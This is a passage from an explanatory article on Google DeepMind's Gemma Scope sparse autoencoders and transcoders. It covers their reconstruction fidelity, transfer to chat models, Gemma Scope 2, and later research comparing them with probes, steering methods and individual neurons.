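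The reconstructions are also shorter than the activations, with an average length of 138 against 149. This is due to their error in direction, not the shrinkage that JumpReLU was meant to remove. The average cosine similarity between reconstruction and activation is 0.92, an angle of about 23 degrees. At that angle, the length that minimises the squared error is 0.92 times the activation's length, close to the measured ratio of 0.93. Neuronpedia also lists a relative reconstruction bias of 1.00, the value for an SAE that doesn't systematically make its outputs too small.

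### Differences between sites

Residual-stream SAEs consistently have a higher delta loss than attention or MLP SAEs, although FVU is roughly the same at all three sites. Lieberum and colleagues conjecture that this is because the residual stream carries everything later layers receive from earlier ones, while a single sublayer contributes only a small part of it.

For example, suppose an MLP's output accounts for 4% of the variance of the residual stream. If an SAE on that output and an SAE on the residual stream both have an FVU of 0.2, the first introduces an error equal to 0.8% of the residual stream's variance and the second an error of 20%. The team points out that replacing activations with their mean also does far more damage in the residual stream than in a single sublayer. A low delta loss for an MLP SAE may therefore mean only that Gemma 2 performs almost as well without that MLP,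 so delta loss is a poor way to compare SAEs at different sites.

L0 counts every active latent equally, however much each one affects the model's output. To measure how evenly this effect is distributed, the team estimated each active latent's effect on the model's score for the correct next token. They converted the sizes of these effects into shares $p_i$ that add up to 1, and calculated an effective number of latents, $\exp(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i)$. Two latents with equal shares count as two, but if one has 90% of the effect, they count as only about 1.4. In the middle layers, the effect became more diffuse as more latents were active, especially in the residual stream, so someone using a less sparse SAE has more latents to consider when explaining a prediction. Neither the size of the language model nor the width of the SAE seemed to change how diffuse the effect was.

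### Position in the text

Reconstruction error also depends on a token's position in the text. The team measured this on SAEs of width 131K in the middle layer of the 9B model. At all three sites, the error starts near zero and rises rapidly over the first few tokens. For attention SAEs, it then levels off after about 100 tokens, while for residual-stream SAEs it levels off more gradually. For MLP SAEs, it peaks around the tenth token and then declines slightly.

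Lieberum and colleagues speculate that attention is most useful when it has a lot of earlier text to draw on, so its outputs become more complicated as the text goes on. Much of what MLPs compute involves local patterns such as common word sequences, which need little context. The delta loss measurements were too noisy to confirm the effect, though values seemed slightly lower on the first few tokens, particularly in the residual stream.

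In a sequence of 1,024 tokens, the first ten contribute only 1% of the terms in the average, so these easy tokens hardly affect the published curves. They would matter much more in an evaluation on short prompts.

### Wider SAEs and feature splitting

At equal L0, wider SAEs reconstruct activations more faithfully. The team showed this at layer 20 of the 9B model using SAEs with 16K to 524K latents, trained with matching sparsity coefficients. The widest available SAE isn't necessarily the best choice, though, because feature splitting means that the extra latents don't always represent new concepts.

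Lieberum and colleagues think the sparsity penalty may encourage this by favouring single latents for frequent combinations of concepts. A wide SAE can represent many such combinations, which may take up latents that could otherwise represent concepts the SAE doesn't yet cover. They consider it unclear whether this makes wide SAEs better or worse in practice.

The Gemma Scope paper reports how often each latent was active over 20,000 sequences. In wider SAEs, most latents were active less often, although a cluster of very frequent ones remained. The average frequency has to fall as SAEs get wider if L0, the number of active latents per token, stays about the same. With 50 active latents per token, the average latent is active on one token in 328 in a 16K SAE and one in about 10,500 in a 524K SAE. The lower frequencies are therefore compatible both with wider SAEs finding rare concepts and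 with their splitting common ones.

Later research found a related problem called absorption, in which a specific latent replaces a general one in some contexts. For example, a latent for words beginning with L might be inactive on "lion" because a separate "lion" latent already includes the first letter, so anyone using the general latent to find L words would miss it. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, absorption got worse with width for every design in the SAEBench comparison except Matryoshka SAEs. In a separate test on Gemma 2 2B, Matryoshka SAEs reduced a measure of first-letter absorption from 0.49 to 0.05 at the same sparsity, but explained two percentage points less of the variance.

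### Other kinds of text and lower precision

Lieberum and colleagues measured delta loss on separate parts of the Pile to see whether the SAEs perform worse on some kinds of text, using SAEs of width 65K for the 2B model and 131K for the 9B model. Results were best on DeepMind mathematics, a set of generated exercises, possibly because the text is so formulaic. They were worst on Europarl, the proceedings of the European Parliament in many languages. The team conjectures that this is because the SAEs were trained mostly on English text. They didn't test this by training SAEs on multilingual text, but the Europarl result is a reason to check an SAE's fidelity before using it to study how Gemma 2 handles another language.

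The team trained all SAEs with 32 bits per number, but converting both the SAEs and Gemma 2 to bfloat16, a 16-bit format, made almost no difference to the curves. The conversion halves the memory needed, which is important for circuit analysis because it can involve many SAEs at once. A set with one SAE of width 131K for every site and layer of the 9B model has about 124 billion parameters, which take up nearly 500 gigabytes at 32 bits and 250 at 16 bits.

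### From the base model to the chat model

Most of Gemma Scope's SAEs were trained on base models, but people usually interact with instruction-tuned ones. If the same SAEs work on both kinds of model, researchers don't have to train a second suite. Earlier research had found that SAEs often transfer from base to instruction-tuned models, and Lieberum and colleagues tested whether they do for Gemma 2 9B.

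The comparison SAEs were trained directly on the instruction-tuned (IT) model, using pretraining documents in chat format. Each document sat between a marker for a user's message and a marker for the model's reply. Training used every position except those in the opening marker, whose tokens have unusually large activations and are the same in every document.

The IT model generated 1,024 responses to prompts from the fine-tuning data of Gemini 1.0 Ultra, an earlier Google model. The team then reconstructed the residual stream on these responses with the base SAEs and with the IT SAEs. Both raised the loss only slightly, the base SAEs a little more than the IT SAEs. The gap in FVU was larger, though the base SAEs were still reasonably faithful.

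Lieberum and colleagues speculate that fine-tuning mostly changes how strongly the model uses concepts it already had, and adds some concepts specific to chat. A base SAE has no latents for the new concepts, so its FVU gets worse. If the new concepts have little effect on the next token, delta loss hardly changes. This explanation fits both results, but the team didn't identify the missing concepts or test what they do.

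The comparison may also make the base SAEs look better than they are. The IT SAEs were trained on the chat format but not on real conversations, so they were a weak baseline for reconstructing responses. The team suggested fine-tuning the SAEs on chat data to reduce the error further, and testing them on conversations with several turns. According to Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the developers of the successor suite fine-tuned a version of every base SAE for the corresponding IT model.

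Replacing the IT model's activations with a base SAE's reconstructions sometimes lowered the loss on users' prompts. Lieberum and colleagues explain that fine-tuning teaches the IT model to write good responses, not to predict what users will type, so its predictions on prompts have room to improve. A reconstruction can't be more faithful than the original activation, so delta loss, which measures how well the altered model predicts text, doesn't always show how closely that model resembles the unaltered one.

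In a smaller test using FVU, the base SAEs for the 2B model also transferred well to its IT version, although there were no IT SAEs to compare them with. In another, rescaling the 9B model's IT activations to the average size of the base activations lowered the L0 of each SAE but made the balance between sparsity and error very slightly worse.

### Transcoders

An SAE on an MLP's output shows which directions the output contains, but not how the MLP produced them. Gemma Scope's transcoders for the 2B base model predict an MLP's output from its input, so they can replace the MLP in an analysis.

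The main attraction of transcoders is that they simplify circuit analysis. Suppose a latent in one layer has the score $z_i$ and writes the direction $\mathbf{d}_i$ into the residual stream, and a latent in a later transcoder reads from the stream with the encoder weights $\mathbf{u}_j$. The first latent directly contributes $z_i\,(\mathbf{d}_i\cdot\mathbf{u}_j)$ to the second one's pre-activation. The part in brackets depends only on the weights, so a researcher can calculate it once for all texts. If it is 0.5, a score of 2 contributes 1. With ordinary SAEs, the path goes through the MLP's nonlinear function, so the strength of the connection changes with the text. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* notes that the formula describes the transcoder, and describes Gemma 2 only as far as the transcoder approximates the MLP. The formula also doesn't explain why an attention head moved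 information from one token to another.

Lieberum and colleagues trained the transcoders like the MLP SAEs, with two changes. An SAE's encoder normally starts as the transpose of its decoder, and during training the SAE subtracts the decoder's bias from its input. Neither step makes sense for a transcoder, whose input and output are different kinds of vector, so the team omitted both.

The transcoder's input comes from just after a normalisation step that gives every vector the same length, 48 in the 2B model (the square root of 2,304). The team divided inputs and target outputs by this length. The normalisation step also multiplies each entry by a learned factor, which the team moved into the MLP's weights. This doesn't change Gemma 2's output, but it changes the vector the transcoder receives, so users have to load the model with the same adjustment.

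At equal L0, the transcoders raised the loss more than the MLP-output SAEs did at all six layers compared. An SAE has the easier task because its input is the vector it has to reproduce, while a transcoder has to compute the MLP's output from the MLP's input. Even so, Dunefsky and colleagues had earlier found that transcoders matched or beat SAEs on GPT-2 Small and two Pythia models.

Lieberum and colleagues offer four possible reasons. Transcoders may not scale as well as SAEs to larger models or newer designs such as Gemma 2's gated MLPs, which multiply two signals together where GPT-2 uses one. JumpReLU may improve SAEs more than it improves transcoders. The Gemma Scope transcoders, or the SAEs in the earlier study by Dunefsky and colleagues, may contain an error. Other training details may favour SAEs, since the earlier study used a low learning rate and took no special measures against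 dead latents.

Model size alone seems unlikely to explain the difference, because in the earlier study the advantage of transcoders grew with model size, up to 1.4 billion parameters. Training details are harder to rule out, since Dunefsky and colleagues acknowledged tuning their training for their own method, and Google DeepMind developed its recipe for SAEs.

### Low error and good explanations

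Neither delta loss nor FVU was an agreed measure of an SAE's quality, and each can be misleading. FVU, for example, treats all variation in an activation as equally important, whether or not the model uses it.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes an example from Braun and colleagues in which an ordinary SAE used 593 latents for a cluster around one direction along which the activations varied a lot. At positions after the first token, swapping in values from other texts along this direction barely changed the model's output. A second SAE, which Braun and colleagues trained to preserve the model's output and its activations in later layers, used two latents for the same cluster.

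In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) found a similar split on Gemma 3 4B. They kept only the most active neurons in each MLP and corrected the result with a trained linear map. The corrected neurons had a much higher FVU than transcoders, but they changed the model's next-token probabilities less. Adding more terms to the correction lowered FVU without making the probabilities more accurate. They conclude that some of what transcoders reconstruct is irrelevant to the model's behaviour. However, they trained the linear map partly to preserve the probabilities, which gave the neurons an advantage on that measure.

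Judging an SAE only by the model's output can miss changes in how the model computes that output, since a model can reach the same prediction in different ways. When Braun and colleagues trained SAEs solely to preserve the output, the latents differed between training runs, and the model with the SAE inserted computed its answers differently from the original.

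## How useful has Gemma Scope proved in later research?

Gemma Scope gave researchers outside Google DeepMind access to SAEs for a modern model. They could not easily have trained these SAEs themselves. Some studied the SAEs directly, as Sun and colleagues did with the latents that activate very often. Others used them to examine datasets, or tested them against simpler tools for detecting concepts and steering the model. The SAEs were good at finding patterns nobody had thought to look for, but when researchers already knew which concept they were interested in, simpler methods usually did at least as well.

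### Finding faults in datasets

One such discovery concerns CoLA, a standard collection of English sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that one latent in a 1M-wide Gemma Scope SAE for the 9B model seemed to respond to ungrammatical text. It was often active on sentences that CoLA labels grammatical, many of which did contain mistakes.

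The team then used three language models to judge 1,000 random CoLA sentences. The models' majority vote differed from 25% of the labels, whereas native speakers in an earlier study had disagreed with 13%. The models may reject more sentences than people do, so the true error rate is uncertain.

On the sentences where the vote contradicted the label, a classifier based on this one latent was more accurate than a probe using 128 latents, which clearly beat an ordinary linear probe. Across all sentences, the three were about equally accurate, so the single latent must have done worse on the correctly labelled ones. The team later found that the ordinary probe could also identify the mislabelled sentences.

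Smith and colleagues had a similar experience at Google DeepMind while preparing data to train a detector of harmful requests. A latent for question marks was one of the best at separating harmless prompts from harmful ones, because only the harmless set contained questions. A probe trained on this data could have learned to detect questions instead of harm. The team corrected the data. They doubted that they would have noticed the problem with linear probes alone, unless they had read the prompts by hand.

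Kantamneni and colleagues showed that one can also find such faults by running a trained probe over a large body of text and seeing where it responds most strongly. SAEs are more convenient, since Neuronpedia already has descriptions of many latents. They also break a probe's decision into several parts that a person can inspect separately. The SAEs don't have to belong to the model the detector is for, because the fault is in the data.

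### Steering

Researchers can steer a model with an SAE by adding a latent's decoder direction to the activations to make the latent's concept appear in the output. In *AXBENCH*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared this method with others on the instruction-tuned 2B and 9B models. They tested two layers of each model, with 500 concepts per layer from Neuronpedia's automatic descriptions of Gemma Scope latents. The SAEs for the 2B model were trained on its base version.

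For each concept, the team tried 14 steering strengths on ten instructions, using five of the instructions to choose the best strength and the other five to measure the result. A language model gave each response separate ratings of 0, 1 or 2 for how well it included the concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluent it was. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a single 0 makes the whole score 0, as when a response mentions the concept but ignores the instruction.

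AxBench also tested how well each method detects a concept in text. It measured this using AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a random passage with the concept above a random passage without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The table gives averages over the four layers.

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning a small set of added weights) | not tested | 0.615 |
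| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE latent chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not tested |

Difference-in-means, one of the simplest ways to find a direction, subtracts the average activation on text without the concept from the average on text with it. It steered better than the SAE latent on about 59% of concepts, counting ties as half a win. Both were far behind prompting, which only asks the model to include the concept.

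Much of the SAEs' poor detection score comes from the latents' descriptions. When Wu and colleagues ignored these and used labelled examples to find the best latent for each concept, the AUC rose from 0.695 to 0.917, though this was hardly better than counting words. Steering didn't improve. They acknowledge that the SAEs performed poorly at least partly because Neuronpedia's descriptions tend to focus on particular tokens and miss broader concepts.

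Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that better labels make SAEs much more competitive. They took posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag each post with topics such as "baseball". For each tag, they looked for latents active on a large share of the tokens in posts with that tag and on few tokens elsewhere. After discarding rare tags and latents that seemed to have little effect on the output, they kept the 50 best latent-tag pairs. They steered the 9B chat model at layers 17 and 32 by fixing each latent at a chosen value, and scored the responses as in AxBench.

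For several forums, the latents scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench. Prompting still did better overall, but the latents nearly matched it on the rating for including the concept. The method also worked at layer 17, which the team had not used while developing it. Randomly chosen latents with their Neuronpedia descriptions scored about as poorly as they had in AxBench. Latents that the new method selected did better even with their Neuronpedia descriptions, so the choice of latent matters as well as the wording of its description.

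The comparison with LoRA is weaker than it looks because Jørgensen and Hansen took the LoRA score from AxBench and did not rerun LoRA on their own tags. Prompting scored higher with the new tags, which are simpler than Neuronpedia's descriptions, and LoRA might have too. They also present choosing a separate strength for each latent as a departure from AxBench, but Wu and colleagues had already chosen a separate strength for each concept.

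Keeping only the 50 best pairs shows that some Gemma Scope latents steer well, but it doesn't help a user whose concept isn't among them. Jørgensen and Hansen don't recommend the method for products, calling steering "an exercise in *controlled* damage". They value it more as a way to check interpretations of latents. If strengthening a latent labelled "baseball" makes the model write about baseball, the label is probably right.

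### Detecting concepts with probes

In principle, SAEs have a better chance of being useful for probing. A linear probe has thousands of weights, so it can fit accidental patterns in a small or noisy training set. A probe restricted to a few meaningful latents should be less likely to do so.

Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether one sentence follows logically from another. They used activations from layer 20 of the 9B model and Gemma Scope SAEs of width 16K, 131K and 1M, choosing the least sparse SAE at each width because it gave the best probes. For each task, they trained a classifier on the 16 or 128 latents whose average activity differed most between the two classes. They compared these classifiers with five standard methods applied directly to the activations, including logistic regression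 (the usual linear probe) and small neural networks.

The team imagined a researcher who tries every available method and keeps the one that does best on validation data. With plenty of balanced training data, the researcher would choose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance on new data would be slightly worse than without SAE probes as an option. SAE probes also didn't help on average when training examples were scarce or one class was rare, and an ordinary probe did better than an SAE probe when some labels were wrong.

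They also did worse when the test data differed from the training data. In one task, the probe had to detect the phrase "living room". One latent did this almost perfectly in English, with an AUC of 0.99, but reached only 0.64 on a French translation of the text. The latent was specific to the English phrase, although its description, "mentions of living rooms", isn't limited to English.

Researchers at Anthropic had earlier reported a slight advantage for SAE probes in detecting biology-related misuse. They used each latent's highest value anywhere in the prompt, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues had used only its value at the last token. When Kantamneni's team switched to the highest value, the share of tasks on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% when they added a stronger baseline, a probe that learns which tokens to focus on. The Anthropic result may therefore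 reflect a weak baseline or a task that happens to suit SAEs.

### Google DeepMind's own test

Smith and colleagues tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, a task with a direct safety use. They worked at layer 20 of the instruction-tuned 9B model, with 4,046 training examples and 3,850 test examples from different sources. Some prompts disguised a harmful request, for example as role play. Others contained harmful-looking text but asked for something innocent, such as a word count. The test set used disguises and innocent tasks that did not appear in training, so a probe couldn't succeed just by recognising them.

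An ordinary linear probe had an AUC of 1.0 on the training data and above 0.999 on the new kinds of prompt. The best single latent couldn't fit the training data. Probes on about 20 latents fitted that data and did well on similar prompts, but they did distinctly worse on the new kinds, the opposite of what the team had expected.

Fine-tuning the SAEs on real conversations closed only about half of the gap to the linear probe. The comparison was slightly unfair to the SAEs, because using them to clean the data had also helped the linear probe.

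Another experiment showed that the reconstructions were missing some of the relevant information. Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on the original SAEs' reconstructions instead of the true activations. Performance fell by only 0.002 on held-out prompts like those in training, but by 0.048 on the new kinds of prompt.

The team couldn't tell why the sparse probes failed. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE wouldn't isolate it. The SAEs may also have missed some of the directions that matter, or represented misleading patterns just as clearly as useful ones.

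In March 2025, the team announced that it was "deprioritising fundamental SAE research for the moment". Its own result alone would not have justified this, but other groups had found similar weaknesses when using SAEs for probing, steering and unlearning (making a model forget something). The few successes against fair baselines were mostly in narrow settings, such as stopping a model from writing regular expressions, a notation for text patterns. Smith and colleagues thought a real breakthrough in interpretability should have produced convincing successes more easily, and speculated that the field had invested too much in SAEs.

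The team still recommended SAEs for exploring puzzling model behaviour and for finding misleading patterns in data. They also saw value in research on why SAEs fail and how to train them with less compute, but saw less value in further small gains in fidelity at a given sparsity. They turned to other subjects, including what changes between versions of a model and how models reason in text.

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a later, broader shift at Anthropic. The interpretability team's main aim had been to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components. By December 2026 it was prioritising work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring a model's activations for misbehaviour that the model doesn't put into words.

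### What Gemma Scope 2 changed

Google DeepMind nevertheless released a second suite in December 2025, for the Gemma 3 models. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) explain that a surge of research using SAEs to study circuits and model behaviour prompted the release. The new suite covers every layer of all five model sizes, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, whereas the first had SAEs at only three layers of Gemma 2 27B.

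Google DeepMind made several changes to address known faults in the 2024 SAEs. A new penalty on very frequent latents eliminated every latent active on more than 10% of tokens. The sparsity penalty now targets a chosen L0, so the developers no longer have to find the right coefficient by trial and error. They also used a version of the Matryoshka loss to reduce absorption. Finally, they briefly trained a few SAEs further to preserve the model's predictions as well as its activations, which should make those SAEs less likely to use latents for variation that doesn't affect the model's output.

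For the chat versions, the developers trained on Gemma 3's own responses to real user prompts, much as Smith and colleagues had recommended.

The transcoders come with and without a skip connection, an extra matrix $\mathbf{W}_{\text{skip}}$ that carries the MLP's input $\mathbf{x}$ straight to the output:

$$\hat{\mathbf{y}} = \mathbf{W}_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}} + \mathbf{W}_{\text{skip}}\,\mathbf{x}$$

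Part of what an MLP does is close to multiplying its input by a fixed matrix. An ordinary transcoder, like those in the 2024 release, has to use latents for this part. The skip connection handles it with a matrix instead, which leaves the latents free for the rest. Adding the connection lowered the reconstruction error at a given L0. The matrix has no latents to interpret, but researchers can still trace the effect of earlier latents through it because it is linear.

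Gemma Scope 2 also includes networks that cover several layers at once. A concept can persist or build up across layers, so separate SAEs may represent it several times. Crosscoders learn one shared set of latents for four layers. Cross-layer transcoders use one set of latents to predict the outputs of all the MLPs, but the number of weights grows with the square of the number of layers, so the team trained them only for the two smallest models. On an example prompt for the 1B model, cross-layer transcoders needed fewer latents than single-layer transcoders to account for the same share of the influence on the prediction.

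McDougall and colleagues evaluate fidelity, latent frequency and how easy the latents are to explain. They list comparisons with simple baselines on practical tasks among the open problems, so these improvements don't yet address the negative results of 2025.

Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, used the new suite to study what fine-tuning changes inside a model, one of the questions from the 2024 list. After Gemma 3 1B was fine-tuned on a logical reasoning task, its layer 22 activations still had a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the originals, but the latent scores from an SAE of width 262K had a similarity of only 0.56. Chopra concludes that fine-tuning changes more than the raw activations suggest. Some of the difference is expected with JumpReLU, though, because a tiny change that moves a score across its threshold switches the latent on or off.

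### The renewed case for neurons

SAEs became popular largely because individual neurons seemed to mix too many concepts to interpret. In 2026, several groups challenged this view. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAEs, and used the neurons to trace circuits without training an SAE.

Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, goes further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* and argues that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in Alibaba's Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative values separately. Many responses that seem unrelated are extensions of an original one. For example, a neuron that first detected the letters "iy" grew to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". The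 estimate depends on how many weak activations one includes and what counts as a single job.

A companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested the idea on a Qwen model that divides its MLPs into many "experts" and uses only some of them on each token. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of expert neuron activations raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. AI agents also wrote descriptions of the neurons, and a language model using these descriptions was 95% accurate at distinguishing passages that activated a neuron from random text.

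*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic's fellows programme, offers a reason why neurons looked so mixed. It examines what each neuron adds to the residual stream as well as what activates it. One neuron in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B responds to two seemingly unrelated concepts, a password-cracking tool and the author of a gospel. In both cases it promotes the word "John", for John the Ripper and for the apostle. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

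Unlike SAEs, neurons need no extra training and reproduce the MLP without reconstruction error. But they don't solve every problem that SAEs had in practical tests. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that selected neurons steer models about as well as trained methods, but usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

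It is also unclear how well the approach scales. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a pseudonymous reply to Goodfire, measured how many neurons 23 open models need per token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%. Larger models needed more neurons, but a smaller share of their total. In Gemma 3, the number rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to 286,000 in the largest, while the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%.

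The largest model has 62 layers, so that is about 4,600 neurons per layer, while a single-layer SAE in Gemma Scope 2 has an L0 of 10 to 150. The comparison is rough because the neuron test pruned every layer at once, whereas researchers usually evaluate SAEs at one site at a time. A circuit for one prediction can also be much smaller than the set of neurons the whole model needs.

Within Gemma Scope, this work mainly weakens the case for the MLP SAEs and transcoders, since researchers could study the neurons directly. These studies didn't repeat the main interpretability tests on Gemma 2, so we don't yet know how readable its neurons are. The residual stream and attention outputs have no neurons, and researchers can still use SAEs to find which concepts are present there without naming them in advance.
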